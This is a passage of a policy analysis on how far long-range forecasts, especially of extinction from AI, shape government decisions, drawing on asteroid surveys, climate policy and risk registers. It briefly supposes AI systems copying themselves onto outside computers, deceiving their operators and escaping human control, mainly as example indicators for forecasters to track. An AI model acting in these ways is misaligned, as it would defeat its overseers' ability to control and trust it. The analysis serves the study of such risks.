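### Incentives, interest and reasons

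Several interviewees thought that using the prediction market could harm an analyst's career. The market counts a junior analyst's forecast as heavily as a senior one's, which threatens people who have built a reputation on expertise. It also records mistakes, and one interviewee could see why mid-level bureaucrats would be "very apprehensive" about that. Others described analysts who work on narrow tasks and have no reason to try new methods unless a superior asks for them. One said that in government "the only stuff that comes out is mandated".

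The interviewees who stressed lack of interest mostly doubted that the forecasts were useful. One argued that most major foreign-policy choices don't depend on whether the chance of something is 20 or 40 percent. That would mean few policies have a break-even probability between those two figures. This may be true of many decisions, but experiments have found that small differences in probability can influence national security professionals' choices. Another interviewee complained that the platforms' designers had tried to make analysis "more accurate rather than more useful" by asking about whatever they could measure.

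Samotin and colleagues conclude that lack of interest among policymakers is the most fundamental obstacle. Most of the interviewees who mentioned it wanted a senior "champion", ideally someone who controlled a budget. If such a person asked to see forecasts, analysts would have a reason to supply them, and more people would learn how accurate they were. One interviewee thought that a few stories about forecasts that had changed a senior official's mind would do more than any rigorous study of accuracy. The conclusion is plausible, but it rests on this reasoning, because the shares of interviewees who cited each explanation don't separate lack of interest from the other two leading ones. Any progress that depends on a champion is also fragile, because senior officials change jobs.

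Opacity probably matters more than the 8 percent suggests. When the researchers asked what an intelligence report should include alongside a crowd forecast, most people wanted an explanation of the method. Others asked who the forecasters were, how well they had done before or what evidence they had used. The researchers discuss one interviewee's remark under lack of interest, but the remark was that readers struggled to interpret a probability without the logic behind it. Some officials who seemed bored by probabilities might therefore have been interested if the reasoning had been explained. *The rationale shaped hole at the heart of forecasting* similarly argues that missing sources, models and base rates can put off academics, journalists and executives altogether.

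The interviewees disagreed about remedies. Sixty percent would require analysts to mention crowd forecasts in their reports and explain any disagreement with them. One supporter thought this would make it harder for superiors to pick only the evidence they liked. Opponents expected analysts to meet the requirement without seriously considering the forecasts. When asked who should run a future platform, eight people named the National Intelligence Council, which had already given up the first one, and ten named the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

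### Testimony from people who sell and promote forecasting

*Why forecasting fails decision makers* (2026) gives a harsher account. Its author led the British Treasury team that handled the economic response to the war in Ukraine, and now runs the Swift Centre, which holds forecasting workshops for governments and companies. The essay first criticizes forecasters for spending weeks on the wording of questions that nobody in government has asked. Senior officials often don't know which risks to look at, so they need help finding the right question before they need a probability. People who build AI forecasting tools have told the author the same about their users.

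The essay also criticizes clearance, in which senior officials and a minister's private office check advice before the minister reads it. They will probably send back a paper containing a raw percentage as too technical. If the percentage does reach the minister, the minister may not know how to use it, and the author worked with some ministers who could not read a graph properly.

The former official would therefore use numbers earlier in the process. If two colleagues find that their forecasts differ by 40 percentage points, they can work out why and write better advice, even if the final paper contains no probability. This account weakens the evidence from citations. If forecasts improve advice in this way, counting how often reports cite them will miss the effect, which will also be very hard to demonstrate by other means.

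An analyst who spent over a decade at a small forecasting firm agreed in a comment on *Why Forecasting Fails Decision Makers*. The firm's better clients knew the published numbers were not very useful and wanted to question the forecaster about the assumptions behind them. Other clients cared only about the number, however often the analyst tried to start that discussion.

Siegel's testimony covers many more organisations, as his companies have worked with more than 150 businesses, government agencies and think tanks since 2006. He reports that clients left because too few employees took part or because managers did not use the results, never because the software was poor or the forecasts were inaccurate. He says managers welcomed forecasts that supported their plans but ignored accurate warnings about late product launches or overspent budgets, because acting on the warnings would have meant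 admitting a mistake or giving up some control.

This fits the American interviews but is not independent of them, because Siegel's company supplied software for the market the interviewees discussed. He also has a commercial reason to blame culture instead of the product. A client who distrusts the forecasts may stop using them without saying why, and Siegel would then count this as neglect. Still, the peculiarities of intelligence agencies can't easily explain a pattern across 150 organisations.

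Siegel now puts forecasts inside a wider analysis. In his experience, a 63 percent probability on a narrow question makes little impression on senior people, who think in terms of a few plausible futures and the decisions each would require. The German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung takes a similar approach. According to Ingber, officials at its workshops discuss a strategic question, such as the future of NATO's eastern flank, and identify indicators that become questions on its forecasting site. On Glimt, a Swedish site, members of the public answer questions from Ukrainian officials, and Siegel says that some Ukrainian intelligence analysis uses the results. Both projects address questions that officials have raised, but neither has published evidence that its forecasts changed a decision.

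### The 2026 dispute over funding

In 2026 a forecaster who had spent about a year ranked first on the prediction site Manifold urged effective altruists to stop funding forecasting. The critic put the movement's spending on it at nearly $100 million and could find no case where a forecast had demonstrably improved an important decision. Donors to other causes could point to hens freed from cages and lives saved from malaria. The critic accepted that funding forecasting had once been a reasonable gamble, but argued that the funding should end if the gamble fails. In the critic's view, forecasting survives because it is an enjoyable part of the movement's culture and feels productive.

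Josh Rosenberg is chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament. He shared many of the critic's concerns and said the impact to date had fallen far short of his hopes. But he argued that forecasts had influenced important decisions, most of which he could not discuss. The table lists his main examples and what an outsider can check about each.

| Claimed influence | What is public |
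|---|---|
| The institute informed AI companies' policies on when to build more capable models and with what safeguards | Almost nothing, because the details are confidential |
| A finding that AI might match the best human forecasters within about a year interested senior US national security officials | The research, but not who used it or how |
| The 2022 tournament partly inspired a call by the grantmaker Coefficient Giving for better tests of AI | The call for proposals cites the tournament |
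| The International AI Safety Report and RAND reports cite the institute's work | The citations, but not their effect on decisions |

The call for better AI tests is the strongest of these examples because a public document links a forecast to a decision. The tournament's forecasters expected AI to reach the top scores on most existing tests within a few years. Their answers also showed that progress on those tests explained little of the disagreement about AI's impact. Both were good reasons to pay for new tests. But the decision-maker was a grantmaker that already funded forecasting research, not a government, and it used the short-run forecasts rather than the figures for extinction by 2100.

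Confidentiality makes the other claims hard to judge. National security officials and AI companies seldom say what influenced them, so outsiders would see much the same thing whether or not the forecasts had any influence. Rosenberg says that the institute shows its case studies to its funders and lets them judge the value. This provides some scrutiny, but the funders chose these grants and have some reason to be pleased with them. An economist in the same discussion, who works on a platform for forecasting the results of social science studies, offered to describe confidential cases privately to an outside observer. An independent reviewer could accept that offer, interview the officials involved and publish a verdict without the confidential details.

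Forecasters' influence can also be harmful. One critic of the institute thought the superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk from AI was absurdly low, and suspected that the institute's advice had made AI companies' safety policies worse. Rosenberg replied that the advice had mostly concerned biological and cyber attacks that use AI, where superforecasters and experts largely agree. That agreement is reassuring, but it does not show that either group is right.

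Rosenberg would compare forecasting with think tanks and public data projects, whose benefits are also spread out and hard to measure. This is a fairer comparison than malaria nets, since few policy researchers could count the lives their work has saved. Forecasting would still compete with other policy research for the same money. Rosenberg accepted that most of the institute's work should compete with other projects on AI.

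Siegel took a position between the two. He agreed that few decisions had visibly improved, but blamed organisations for ignoring good forecasts. He also thought that critics underestimated how hard it is to reach government. A supplier needs former senior officials to make introductions, then months to arrange a contract, if a suitable kind of contract exists. The former Treasury official described the same problem. The team that trains some 50,000 British policy officials was interested in workshops, as was the Bank of England, but no funder would cover the six months that their procurement process would take. People who offer such services would gain from more spending on them, which is a reason for caution about how much that spending would achieve.

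### What changes when the forecast is for 2100

Most of these obstacles affect short-range and long-range forecasts alike. A forecast for 2100, like one for next year, needs an office responsible for it and a question that some official wants answered. It has to get through the same clearance process, and its readers will want to know the reasons behind it.

Doubts about accuracy are harder to overcome. Supporters of the American market could answer them by publishing its results, but no one can do this for forecasts of extinction by 2100. The 2022 tournament showed that good results on short-run questions are a poor substitute. A champion of these forecasts also has no successful forecast for 2100 to cite to colleagues.

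Analysts' fear of building a record of mistakes may be a smaller obstacle when a question will resolve long after they retire. Unfortunately, they also have less reason to be careful.

Long-range forecasts are also more uncertain. The analyst from the small forecasting firm described markets whose plausible size in 15 years varied by a factor of 10,000. Clients lost interest when the analyst declined to give a single figure. Forecasters of extinction risk have the same problem. A range from almost zero to 12 percent accurately reflects the disagreement over AI, but it may get less attention than a single figure that hides the disagreement.

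Politicians' own time horizons add to the problem. *Rapid policy making* (Dzimwasha, Davison and Hodgkin, 2025), a report for the Institute for Government, a British think tank, draws on a survey of 135 policy officials and 32 interviews. It found that ministers under pressure often want a single, final solution that they can announce quickly. The report attributes this partly to ministers' awareness that their careers may be short, and partly to their reluctance to admit uncertainty in public. Officials then consider fewer options and sideline evidence. The study covered urgent policies but not real emergencies, so it does not show how ministers behave when they have time to think. But urgent work takes up time that ministers and officials would need to consider long-range risks.

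There seem to be no comparable interviews about existential-risk forecasts. The nearest equivalent concerns palaeoclimate evidence, which scientists use to reconstruct the climate before modern measurements began. For *Barriers and facilitators for using palaeoclimate evidence in UK climate decision making*, Boyall, Milner and colleagues (2026) interviewed five palaeoclimate scientists and six British officials who work on climate. The officials thought the evidence gave useful context for current warming, but several could not see how to use it. One said that policymakers who see a graph with only one point every hundred years will ask "what can I do". Another asked why anyone planning for the future should care about events 20,000 years ago.

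Part of the problem was poor communication. At least one of the officials did not know that some palaeoclimate records show changes from year to year. Officials who already knew something about the subject found it easier to suggest uses for the evidence. The study was very small, with few replies after six months of recruiting, and the researchers acknowledge that their belief in the value of palaeoclimate evidence probably influenced it. It also concerned evidence about the distant past, so it is only an indirect guide to how officials would treat forecasts about the distant future.

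Even so, the study suggests that officials can use evidence about the distant future. Boyall and colleagues note that climate policymakers already look ahead to 2100. All six officials preferred to get evidence from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research. They valued its thorough review process and the way it combines thousands of studies. One official who works on foreign policy added that other governments accept its findings. The officials relied less on individual journal articles, which take time to read and often cost money.

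For an official, reading a single tournament report on extinction risk is much like reading a single journal article. For AI, the International AI Safety Report is the closest thing to an IPCC report, and it already cites forecasting research. A trusted review could make long-range forecasts easier to find, explain and defend, but they would still be less reliable than climate projections, which rest on well-understood physics and more than a century of measurements. An honest review would also have to report the wide disagreement over extinction from AI.

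## Public record: far-off risks that did and did not enter policy

Governments have acted on some dangers whose worst effects may be decades or centuries away. NASA has searched for large asteroids since the 1990s, and many countries limit greenhouse gas emissions because of projections that run to 2100. Laws, budgets and official registers record what governments did, so they are a useful check on the reasons officials gave interviewers for ignoring forecasts.

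### Asteroids: from long odds to a survey

An asteroid a kilometre or more across could throw up enough dust to dim the sun for months and halt most of the world's farming. The chance of an impact that threatens civilisation is about one in a few thousand per century, according to a statement from the Southwest Research Institute. If the chance is one in 3,000, or 0.03 percent, it is less than a tenth of the 0.38 percent chance the superforecasters gave for extinction from AI by 2100. Impacts large enough to cause extinction are hundreds of times rarer than those that threaten civilisation.

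In a 1991 statement included in NASA's *U.S. Congressional Hearings and Statements* (2008), the U.S. House science committee called the chances of a large asteroid striking Earth "extremely small" but the consequences "extremely large". It concluded that the government should assess the threat and prepare for it.

NASA took seven more years to make a firm commitment. Morrison (2000), in *NEO News*, gives the sequence as a NASA scientist involved in the effort remembered it. In July 1994 a comet hit Jupiter, and in the same week Congress asked for a plan to find the large asteroids near Earth within ten years. A NASA committee delivered one in 1995, but the agency effectively rejected it in its cover letter to Congress. Early in 1998 there was a false alarm about an asteroid, and several television documentaries covered the danger. That May, NASA promised Congress that it would find 90 percent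 of the near-Earth objects more than a kilometre wide within ten years, and agreed to raise spending on the search to about $3.5 million a year. NASA reached the goal at the end of 2010, about two and a half years late.

The asteroid search reduced the risk without deflecting any asteroids. Astronomers can predict most orbits for decades, so finding an asteroid usually shows that it will miss. If one is on course to hit, governments will probably have years to respond. In 2002, Morrison testified to Congress that the survey had already more than halved the risk of an unforeseen catastrophic impact (SpaceRef, 2002). AI researchers have no equivalent, because they can't inspect the AI systems of 2080 to find out which ones are harmless.

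The survey was also very cheap, at $35 million over ten years. Suppose that an impact would kill a billion people and has a one in 3,000 chance of happening per century, which makes about 333,000 expected deaths. If the survey had only a one in 100 chance of helping to prevent such an impact, it would cost about $10,500 per life saved. That excludes the cost of deflecting an asteroid, which the government would pay only after finding one on course to hit.

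Congress then turned to smaller asteroids. In 2002 NASA's head of space science, Ed Weiler, told legislators that a wider search was premature and that NASA should not take part in one that used ground-based telescopes. The House Committee on Science's *George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act* (2005) nevertheless recommended that NASA track everything at least 100 metres wide. The final law, according to the U.S. Code, set a goal of tracking 90 percent of those at least 140 metres wide within 15 years.

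In explaining why the law was needed, the committee called the threat "serious and credible" and mentioned press accounts of asteroids passing close to Earth, but gave no probability. Asteroids are probably the best example of a very small long-range risk that a legislature has acted on, and even here the legislators seem to have needed only a rough idea of the odds.

The National Academies' *Interim Report on Near-Earth Object Surveys and Hazard Mitigation Strategies* found that the administration had not requested new funds for the 2005 goal of surveying smaller asteroids, and that Congress had not appropriated any. In 2022 Congress acknowledged in the U.S. Code that NASA had missed the 2020 deadline. As of late 2026, the survey is almost six years overdue. NEO Surveyor, a space telescope designed for the search, was due to launch in autumn 2027, according to a statement to the United Nations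 by the International Asteroid Warning Network, IAWN (2025).

### How thresholds worked for a real asteroid

IAWN, a network of observatories and space institutions, issues warnings about particular asteroids. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG), made up of space agencies, advises on deflecting them. The two have agreed in advance what should happen at different levels of risk. The table combines SMPAG's criteria with the size threshold for missions given by the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organisation that works on global risks.

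| Response | Chance of impact | Time until impact | Width of asteroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAWN issues a warning | Above 1% | No limit stated | Over 10 metres |
| Space agencies study possible missions | Above 1% | Within 50 years | Over 50 metres |
| Governments begin planning on the ground | Above 10% | Within 20 years | Over 20 metres |

Each of these is a trigger, an indicator tied in advance to a stated response, much like the capability thresholds that AI companies set for their models. An official who receives the probability doesn't have to work out what response it calls for, because the agencies decided that before anyone knew which asteroid it would apply to.

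The system had its first real test in 2025. On 27 December 2024 a telescope detected an asteroid, 2024 YR4, that might hit Earth on 22 December 2032. Early observations suggested it was 40 to 90 metres wide, enough to cause serious local damage. Its chance of impact passed 1 percent within weeks, and IAWN notified the United Nations on 29 January 2025 (SMPAG, *Summary of the 24th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group*, 2025). No asteroid had met the reporting criteria since the UN adopted its resolution on the subject in 2015.

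The estimate then rose for three weeks and fell sharply in five days. BBC Sky at Night Magazine's *Chance of asteroid hitting Earth is practically zero* (2025) reports that it rose from 1.2 to 2.3 and then 2.6 percent, and peaked at 3.1 percent on 18 February. It fell to 1.5 percent the next day, 0.28 percent the day after and 0.005 percent by 23 February. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) gives a final figure of 0.004 percent.

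A good estimate of the chance that an asteroid will hit Earth should often rise before dropping to almost zero. Suppose the asteroid could cross Earth's path anywhere along a line a million kilometres long, with every point equally likely. Earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide, so the chance of a hit is about 1.3 percent. Better observations shorten the line to 410,000 kilometres. If Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.1 percent, although nothing about the asteroid has changed. If the line then shortens a little more and no longer includes Earth, the chance drops to almost zero. If astronomers' probabilities are well calibrated, about 97 of every 100 asteroids that they give a 3 percent chance of hitting Earth will miss.

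Astronomers had prepared the public for such a reversal. 2024 YR4 reached level 3 on their Torino Scale, which runs from 0 to 10 and combines the chance of an impact with the damage it would do. According to the Space.com article *'That's impact probability zero folks!' Earth safe from 'city-killer' asteroid 2024 YR4*, the official description of level 3 includes a warning that new observations will most likely move the object to level 0. The description also calls for attention from officials if the encounter is less than a decade away, as this one was.

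The thresholds also kept the response proportionate. On 4 February, IAWN's steering committee decided to issue another formal notice only if the chance of impact rose above 10 percent or fell below 1 percent. The chance never reached 10 percent, so no government had to start planning evacuations. Astronomers kept observing, and NASA used the James Webb Space Telescope to narrow the estimate of the asteroid's width to 53 to 67 metres.

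A forecast of extinction by 2100 could have thresholds too, but they would work much less well. The estimate for 2024 YR4 changed because telescopes measured the asteroid's position, and everyone accepted the resulting calculation. When a panel's estimate of AI risk rises from 2 to 4 percent, the cause may be new evidence, different respondents, or just a change of mood.

### Climate projections and their conversion into policy

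Climate scientists have brought projections to 2100 into policy, mostly without giving a probability of catastrophe. The IPCC uses scenarios, which are sets of assumptions about future emissions. Its 2021 report did not say how likely each scenario was, but projected warming by the end of the century of about 1.4°C if emissions fall very fast, 2.7°C if they stay near current levels until mid-century, and 4.4°C if they are very high. A minister can see from these projections how warming depends on what governments do.

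Governments then convert the projections into nearer limits. Warming is roughly proportional to the total carbon dioxide people have ever emitted, at about 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes. Scientists can use this to calculate a carbon budget, the amount people can still emit before warming passes a given level. In 2021 the IPCC estimated that the world could emit 500 billion tonnes from the start of 2020 and have an even chance of staying below 1.5°C, or 400 billion for a two-thirds chance. The budget depends on the probability chosen, and that choice is political. The world has since emitted about 40 billion tonnes a year, using more than half of the 500-billion-tonne budget.

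Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 requires the government to set five-year national carbon budgets about 12 years ahead. The budget for 2033 to 2037, which became law in 2021, is 965 million tonnes of carbon dioxide or its equivalent in other gases. An official in the transport ministry can work with that figure without consulting temperature projections for 2100.

American agencies have used the social cost of carbon, the present value of the damage from one more tonne of carbon dioxide, in cost-benefit analyses of rules on cars, power stations and the like. Economists calculate it by estimating the extra warming and its effects far into the future, then discounting the damage. Because the figure is a standard input to these analyses, the forecast is used without anyone having to find an official who wants it.

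The US government's social cost of carbon, its estimate of the damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide, has changed far more than the science behind it. Under President Obama the central value was around $50 a tonne in recent prices. The first Trump administration cut it to between $1 and $7 by counting only damage inside the United States and using higher discount rates. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency raised it to about $190, and in 2025 the second Trump administration told agencies to stop using it unless the law required them to. The values changed because of choices about whose losses count and how to discount the future, and any official value for preventing extinction would depend on the same choices.

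### What national risk registers have room for

A government that wanted to act on existential risk might start with its risk register, a ranked list of risks with their likelihoods and impacts over a set period. The UK Government published its latest register, the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), on 14 July. It is the public version of a classified assessment and is mainly for emergency planners. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains the method. The register contains 87 risks and 8 linked scenarios. For each, officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which leaves out highly unlikely extremes, and score its likelihood and impact from 1 to 5.

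| Likelihood score | Chance within the period |
|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% |
| 3 | 1% to 5% |
| 4 | 5% to 25% |
| 5 | Above 25% |

The register's assessment period is five years for accidents and natural hazards but two years for attacks and other malicious acts, because malicious threats change faster. A future pandemic scores 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact, among the highest combinations in the register.

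This method suits floods and power cuts, but it would hide most of what forecasters say about extinction. If the risk were spread evenly from 2022 to 2100, the AI experts' 3 percent would come to just under 0.2 percent in any five-year period, and the superforecasters' 0.38 percent would come to 0.024 percent. Both would score 1, so the eightfold disagreement would disappear. The impact scale also has a ceiling, so extinction would score 5, the same as a national power outage.

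The UK government treats AI, climate change and antimicrobial resistance separately as chronic risks, which build up over many years, and leaves them off the matrix of likelihood and impact. Its *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), the government's first assessment of this kind, covers 26 such risks and commits the government to a new edition before the end of the current Parliament. At each update of the main register, officials must show how the chronic risks affect the risks listed there.

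Long-range climate projections reach emergency planners through that requirement. According to the guide, 6.3 million properties in England are at risk of flooding, and climate change could raise this to 8 million by 2050. In an answer in Parallel Parliament's *Climate Change*, a minister likewise describes climate change as making floods and wildfires more frequent and severe. The register includes AI in a similar way, as a technology that makes cyberattacks faster and easier to launch. An AI that escapes human control is harder to include because it isn't a worse version of an emergency that planners already know.

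In February 2026 a British member of Parliament asked whether the next national risk register would include loss-of-control scenarios. The minister replied in *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026) that the science and technology department already had an AI risk register that included them, but made no promise about the national register and gave no probability for them. Defence Online (2026) reports that the national register's July edition added seven risks, including interference in democracy, a cyberattack on the water supply and a widespread digital failure. Loss of control was not among them.

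In the United States, Willis and colleagues wrote a 30-year assessment under the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, looking six times as far ahead as the British register does for natural hazards. The Act covers pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change and emerging technologies. As Pielke (2024) notes in *Global Existential Risks*, the Act had support from both parties, and the Department of Homeland Security published the assessment in the autumn of 2024.

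The Act also requires a strategy for protecting the population in a catastrophe. But it doesn't specify what the long-range estimates it demands are for, and none of its duties depends on how likely the experts think a catastrophe is. The government would have the same obligations under the Act whether the estimate was 2 percent or 0.2 percent, whereas the response to an asteroid differs between those two chances of impact. Two years after publication, there seems to be no public evidence that the assessment changed a budget or a programme, though officials may have used it privately, and two years is a short time in federal budgeting.

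### A scenario with a reader in the White House

One long-range AI forecast, written as a story, reached Vice President JD Vance. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI companies might automate their own research and lose control of the result. In May, the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat interviewed its lead author, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo (Douthat 2025, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*). Later that month, Vance told Douthat in an interview that he had read the paper.

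Vance brought up *AI 2027* unprompted in a published interview, which is good evidence that he knew of the scenario but doesn't show how closely he had read it or whether he believed it. When Douthat asked whether the United States might pause AI development if the technology became dangerous, Vance said he did not know and worried that China would carry on. Some readers of *AI 2027* were encouraged that a vice president would discuss a pause at all. Others thought the interview showed that the scenario had failed, because Vance still saw AI mainly as a race with China. His stated doubt was about whether a pause would work, which a more precise probability of extinction would not have resolved.

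No senior politician seems to have made a similar public statement about the 2022 tournament's probabilities. The closest official use is probably the International AI Safety Report's citation of the Forecasting Research Institute, which is different from using the estimates for 2100 to make a decision.

In this comparison, the story did better only at getting attention. A single reader is a small sample, and *AI 2027* had advantages besides its format, including a prominent interview, a date within the current presidential term, and authors known for earlier predictions. It also had drawbacks, since a detailed story is less likely to come true than any one of its parts, and a reader may remember the year in the title long after the authors have revised it.

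### What voters reward

Elected politicians also have to consider whether preventing a disaster will win them votes. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) studied this using data from more than 3,100 American counties and the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. It compared federal spending on disaster relief and on preparedness in the three years before each election with the vote for the president's party. The method compares each county with itself at other elections and removes national swings, so permanent differences between places such as Florida and Ohio do not affect the results.

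An increase in relief spending from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of 0.77 percentage points in vote share for the president's party, or about $27,000 per extra vote. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect, and the estimate was slightly below zero.

Yet preparedness was a good investment. Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on it prevented $7.37 of damage in the next four-year election cycle and about $15 over time, after discounting. These figures are rough. The margin of error on the main estimate implies a long-run benefit of about $3 to $27, and the next project funded might do less good than the average one. Even $3 is a good return, but between 1985 and 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness.

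When Healy and Malhotra separated disaster relief paid to individuals from help for whole communities, such as clearing debris, only the payments to individuals won votes. Voters may simply be rewarding money they receive. Healy and Malhotra also tested whether voters ignored preparedness because its benefits arrive after the president has left office. They found no reward even for projects that started and finished within one term, which makes that explanation less likely.

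Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) argue in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* that voters do care about prevention. In two national surveys, one of 2,932 adults, large majorities wanted more spending on prevention, even if it meant higher taxes or less relief. Respondents also favoured hypothetical candidates who spent on prevention over those who spent on relief. The samples were not random, and respondents gave up nothing by supporting prevention in a survey. Stronger evidence comes from the paper's finding that ballot measures on disaster prevention passed as often as other measures.

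Both studies can be right, because people may want prevention but not reward politicians for it if they rarely hear about it, whereas relief follows a disaster that is already in the news. Gilens and colleagues cite research showing that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief. If so, politicians could gain by publicising prevention, and voters' short-sightedness would be a smaller obstacle than it seems.

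Politicians would find it even harder to get credit for preventing extinction than for preventing floods. A town can see that a new flood wall held, but nobody will be able to identify the year in which a policy prevented human extinction. There would also be no relief spending afterwards for voters to reward. Still, both studies covered weather, and the newer one also covered disease, so applying their findings to AI is a guess.

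### Which differences explain the results

Asteroids and climate change differ from AI extinction in several ways that might explain why governments have done more about them.

| | Large asteroids | Climate change | Extinction from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed physical model | Yes | Yes | No |
| Frequent smaller events | Yes, small asteroids often explode in the atmosphere | Yes, heatwaves and floods | Some incidents, but experts dispute what they imply |
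| Responsible agency | NASA | In some countries | Partly, as in Britain |
| Cheap first steps | Yes | Some, but deep cuts are costly | Yes, such as incident reporting |
| Memorable event or story | Comet hitting Jupiter | Extreme weather | *AI 2027* |
| Result by late 2026 | One survey finished, one overdue, triggers in use | Legal limits in some countries, reversals in the United States | Official attention, but no known response tied to a probability for 2100 |

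Three cases are too few to show which of the five differences matter, since five yes-or-no differences can combine in 32 ways. Asteroids have every advantage and extinction from AI lacks the first, a physical model, so the table is consistent with physical models being decisive. It is equally consistent with several advantages being needed together. The selection of cases is also biased, since people remember asteroids and climate change as examples partly because governments acted on them.

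Changes within a single case are more informative because much else stays the same. Between 1991 and 1998, the estimated odds of a large impact on Earth hardly changed, but a comet hit Jupiter, a false alarm made the news, and NASA went from rejecting a survey to promising one. This suggests that the two events helped change NASA's position, although a small group of scientists had worked on the survey plan throughout and might have succeeded anyway.

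The two asteroid surveys suggest that cost matters too. NASA ran both, using the same physics. It could find most of the kilometre-wide asteroids for a few million dollars a year, but the search for smaller ones needed new telescopes, and Congress passed the law without paying for them. The smaller asteroids are also less dangerous, which may be another reason for the delay.

The social cost of carbon shows that an agreed physical model is not enough to settle policy. Successive administrations had access to the same climate science but reached values that differed more than twentyfold. *AI 2027* suggests that a good story is not enough either. It reached the vice president, but the pause he was considering could be enormously expensive and depended on China. Nobody knows what would have happened if the scenario had come with a $35 million request instead.

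Researchers could better test these explanations by rating a few hundred risks from many countries' registers on the strength of their models, their precursors, their agency and the cost of a first step. They would have to rate the risks before looking at how much each government spent. The British register alone would supply 95 entries, but none has a horizon longer than five years.

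## Elicitation studies: finding near-term indicators of long-term risk

Nobody can measure how close the world is to an AI catastrophe in 2080, but some events in the next few years ought to change people's estimates of the risk. Researchers have asked forecasters which events those are, how likely each one is, and how much it would change their estimate for 2100. Officials can use the answers as a list of events to watch for.

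### From one distant question to a cluster of near ones

A question cluster is a set of short-run questions that bear on the same long-run question. For extinction from AI by 2100, the short-run questions might be whether an AI will copy itself onto outside computers by 2030, whether a leading developer will report that a model deceived its operators, and whether the United States and China will sign a safety agreement. Organisers can score forecasters on each of these within a few years.

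A good cluster of indicators covers different parts of the path to disaster. The 2022 tournament's four questions on AI progress did not, because rapid improvement in language models drove all four results.

An official with a list of indicators needs to know how they combine. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of extinction at 1 percent and the chance of a particular indicator happening at 20 percent. If it happens, the forecaster will raise the extinction estimate to 3 percent, and if it doesn't, lower it to 0.5 percent. If five such indicators all happen, the estimate should rise to about 73 percent if each is separate evidence, but only to 3 percent if all five are symptoms of a single development.

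### Conditional trees and how to score an indicator

A conditional tree shows this as a diagram. Each branching point is an event that may or may not happen, and the end of each branch gives the probability of the long-run outcome if events follow that path. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tested the method on extinction from AI and found that people could learn the basics in about ten minutes.

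The probabilities on the branches, weighted by how likely each branch is, have to average back to the starting estimate. In the example, 20 percent of 3 plus 80 percent of 0.5 is 1. This rule also limits how far an event can raise the estimate, so an event with a 20 percent chance of happening can't raise a 1 percent estimate above 5 percent. Many forecasters broke the rule at first and were asked during the survey to revise their answers.

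One simple way to compare indicators is the Evidence Ratio:

Evidence Ratio = (mean forecast if the event happens − mean forecast if it does not) / spread of forecasts within each branch

If a group's mean is 3 percent on one branch and 0.5 percent on the other, the gap is 2.5 percentage points. With a typical spread of 1 point within each branch, the ratio of gap to spread is 2.5. With a spread of 5 points, it is 0.5, and the gap could easily come from a few people's opinions. The ratio doesn't account for how likely the event is. It is also lower when members' initial estimates are far apart, even if every member would treble their estimate.

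McCaslin and colleagues used a measure called value of information, which does include the event's probability. It builds on the logarithmic score. Write *p* for the current estimate of the catastrophe and *q* for the new estimate after some piece of news. If *q* is right, the expected improvement in the forecaster's score from switching to it is:

D(*q*, *p*) = *q* × ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) × ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

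The value of an indicator is the average of this improvement over both possible answers. If the event has probability *c*, and the estimate becomes *p*₁ if it happens and *p*₀ if it does not, then:

Value of information = *c* × D(*p*₁, *p*) + (1 − *c*) × D(*p*₀, *p*)

The most valuable news possible would be whether the catastrophe itself will happen. Its value is −*p* × ln(*p*) − (1 − *p*) × ln(1 − *p*), and dividing by this maximum turns an indicator's value into a percentage. For the example:

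1. If the event happens, the estimate moves from 1 to 3 percent, and D is 0.0132.
2. If it does not, the estimate moves from 1 to 0.5 percent, and D is 0.0015.
3. The value of information is 0.2 × 0.0132 + 0.8 × 0.0015, or about 0.0039.
4. The maximum for a 1 percent estimate is 0.0560, so the indicator scores 6.9 percent.

Learning whether the event happens would thus remove an average of about 7 percent of the forecaster's uncertainty. A far more alarming event, which would raise the estimate from 1 to 30 percent, scores only 1.4 percent if it has a one in 1,000 chance of happening.

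The percentage allows comparisons between people who start from different estimates. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues give the example of someone who starts at 20 percent and considers an event with a 35 percent chance of happening. That person would move to 28 percent if it happened and 15.7 percent if it didn't. These moves are much bigger in percentage points, but the indicator scores only 2.08 percent because this person has far more uncertainty to remove.

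### What 24 interviews produced

McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. The interviewers asked each person for the probability of extinction from AI by 2100, then for events that would change that estimate and had at least a 10 percent chance of happening. They offered $1,000 for any interview that led to one of the most valuable questions. Staff then turned the suggestions into 75 forecasting questions.

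Eight superforecasters rated all 75 questions, spending about a minute on each. The researchers used these ratings, along with rankings by colleagues who knew the experts' views well, to choose a shortlist. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each shortlisted question. They also rated ten popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. Eleven experts each rated part of the shortlist, so each question got only four to six expert ratings.

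The table shows the six indicators that scored highest with the superforecasters. Scores are average percentages of the maximum value of information.

| Indicator | What has to happen | Chance, according to superforecasters | Superforecasters' score | Experts' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass deaths and a weak response, by 2050 | AI kills over 1 million people within a year without any human in control intending it, and a panel finds that the world's response cut the chance of a repeat by less than 10% | 6% | 6.34% | Not asked |
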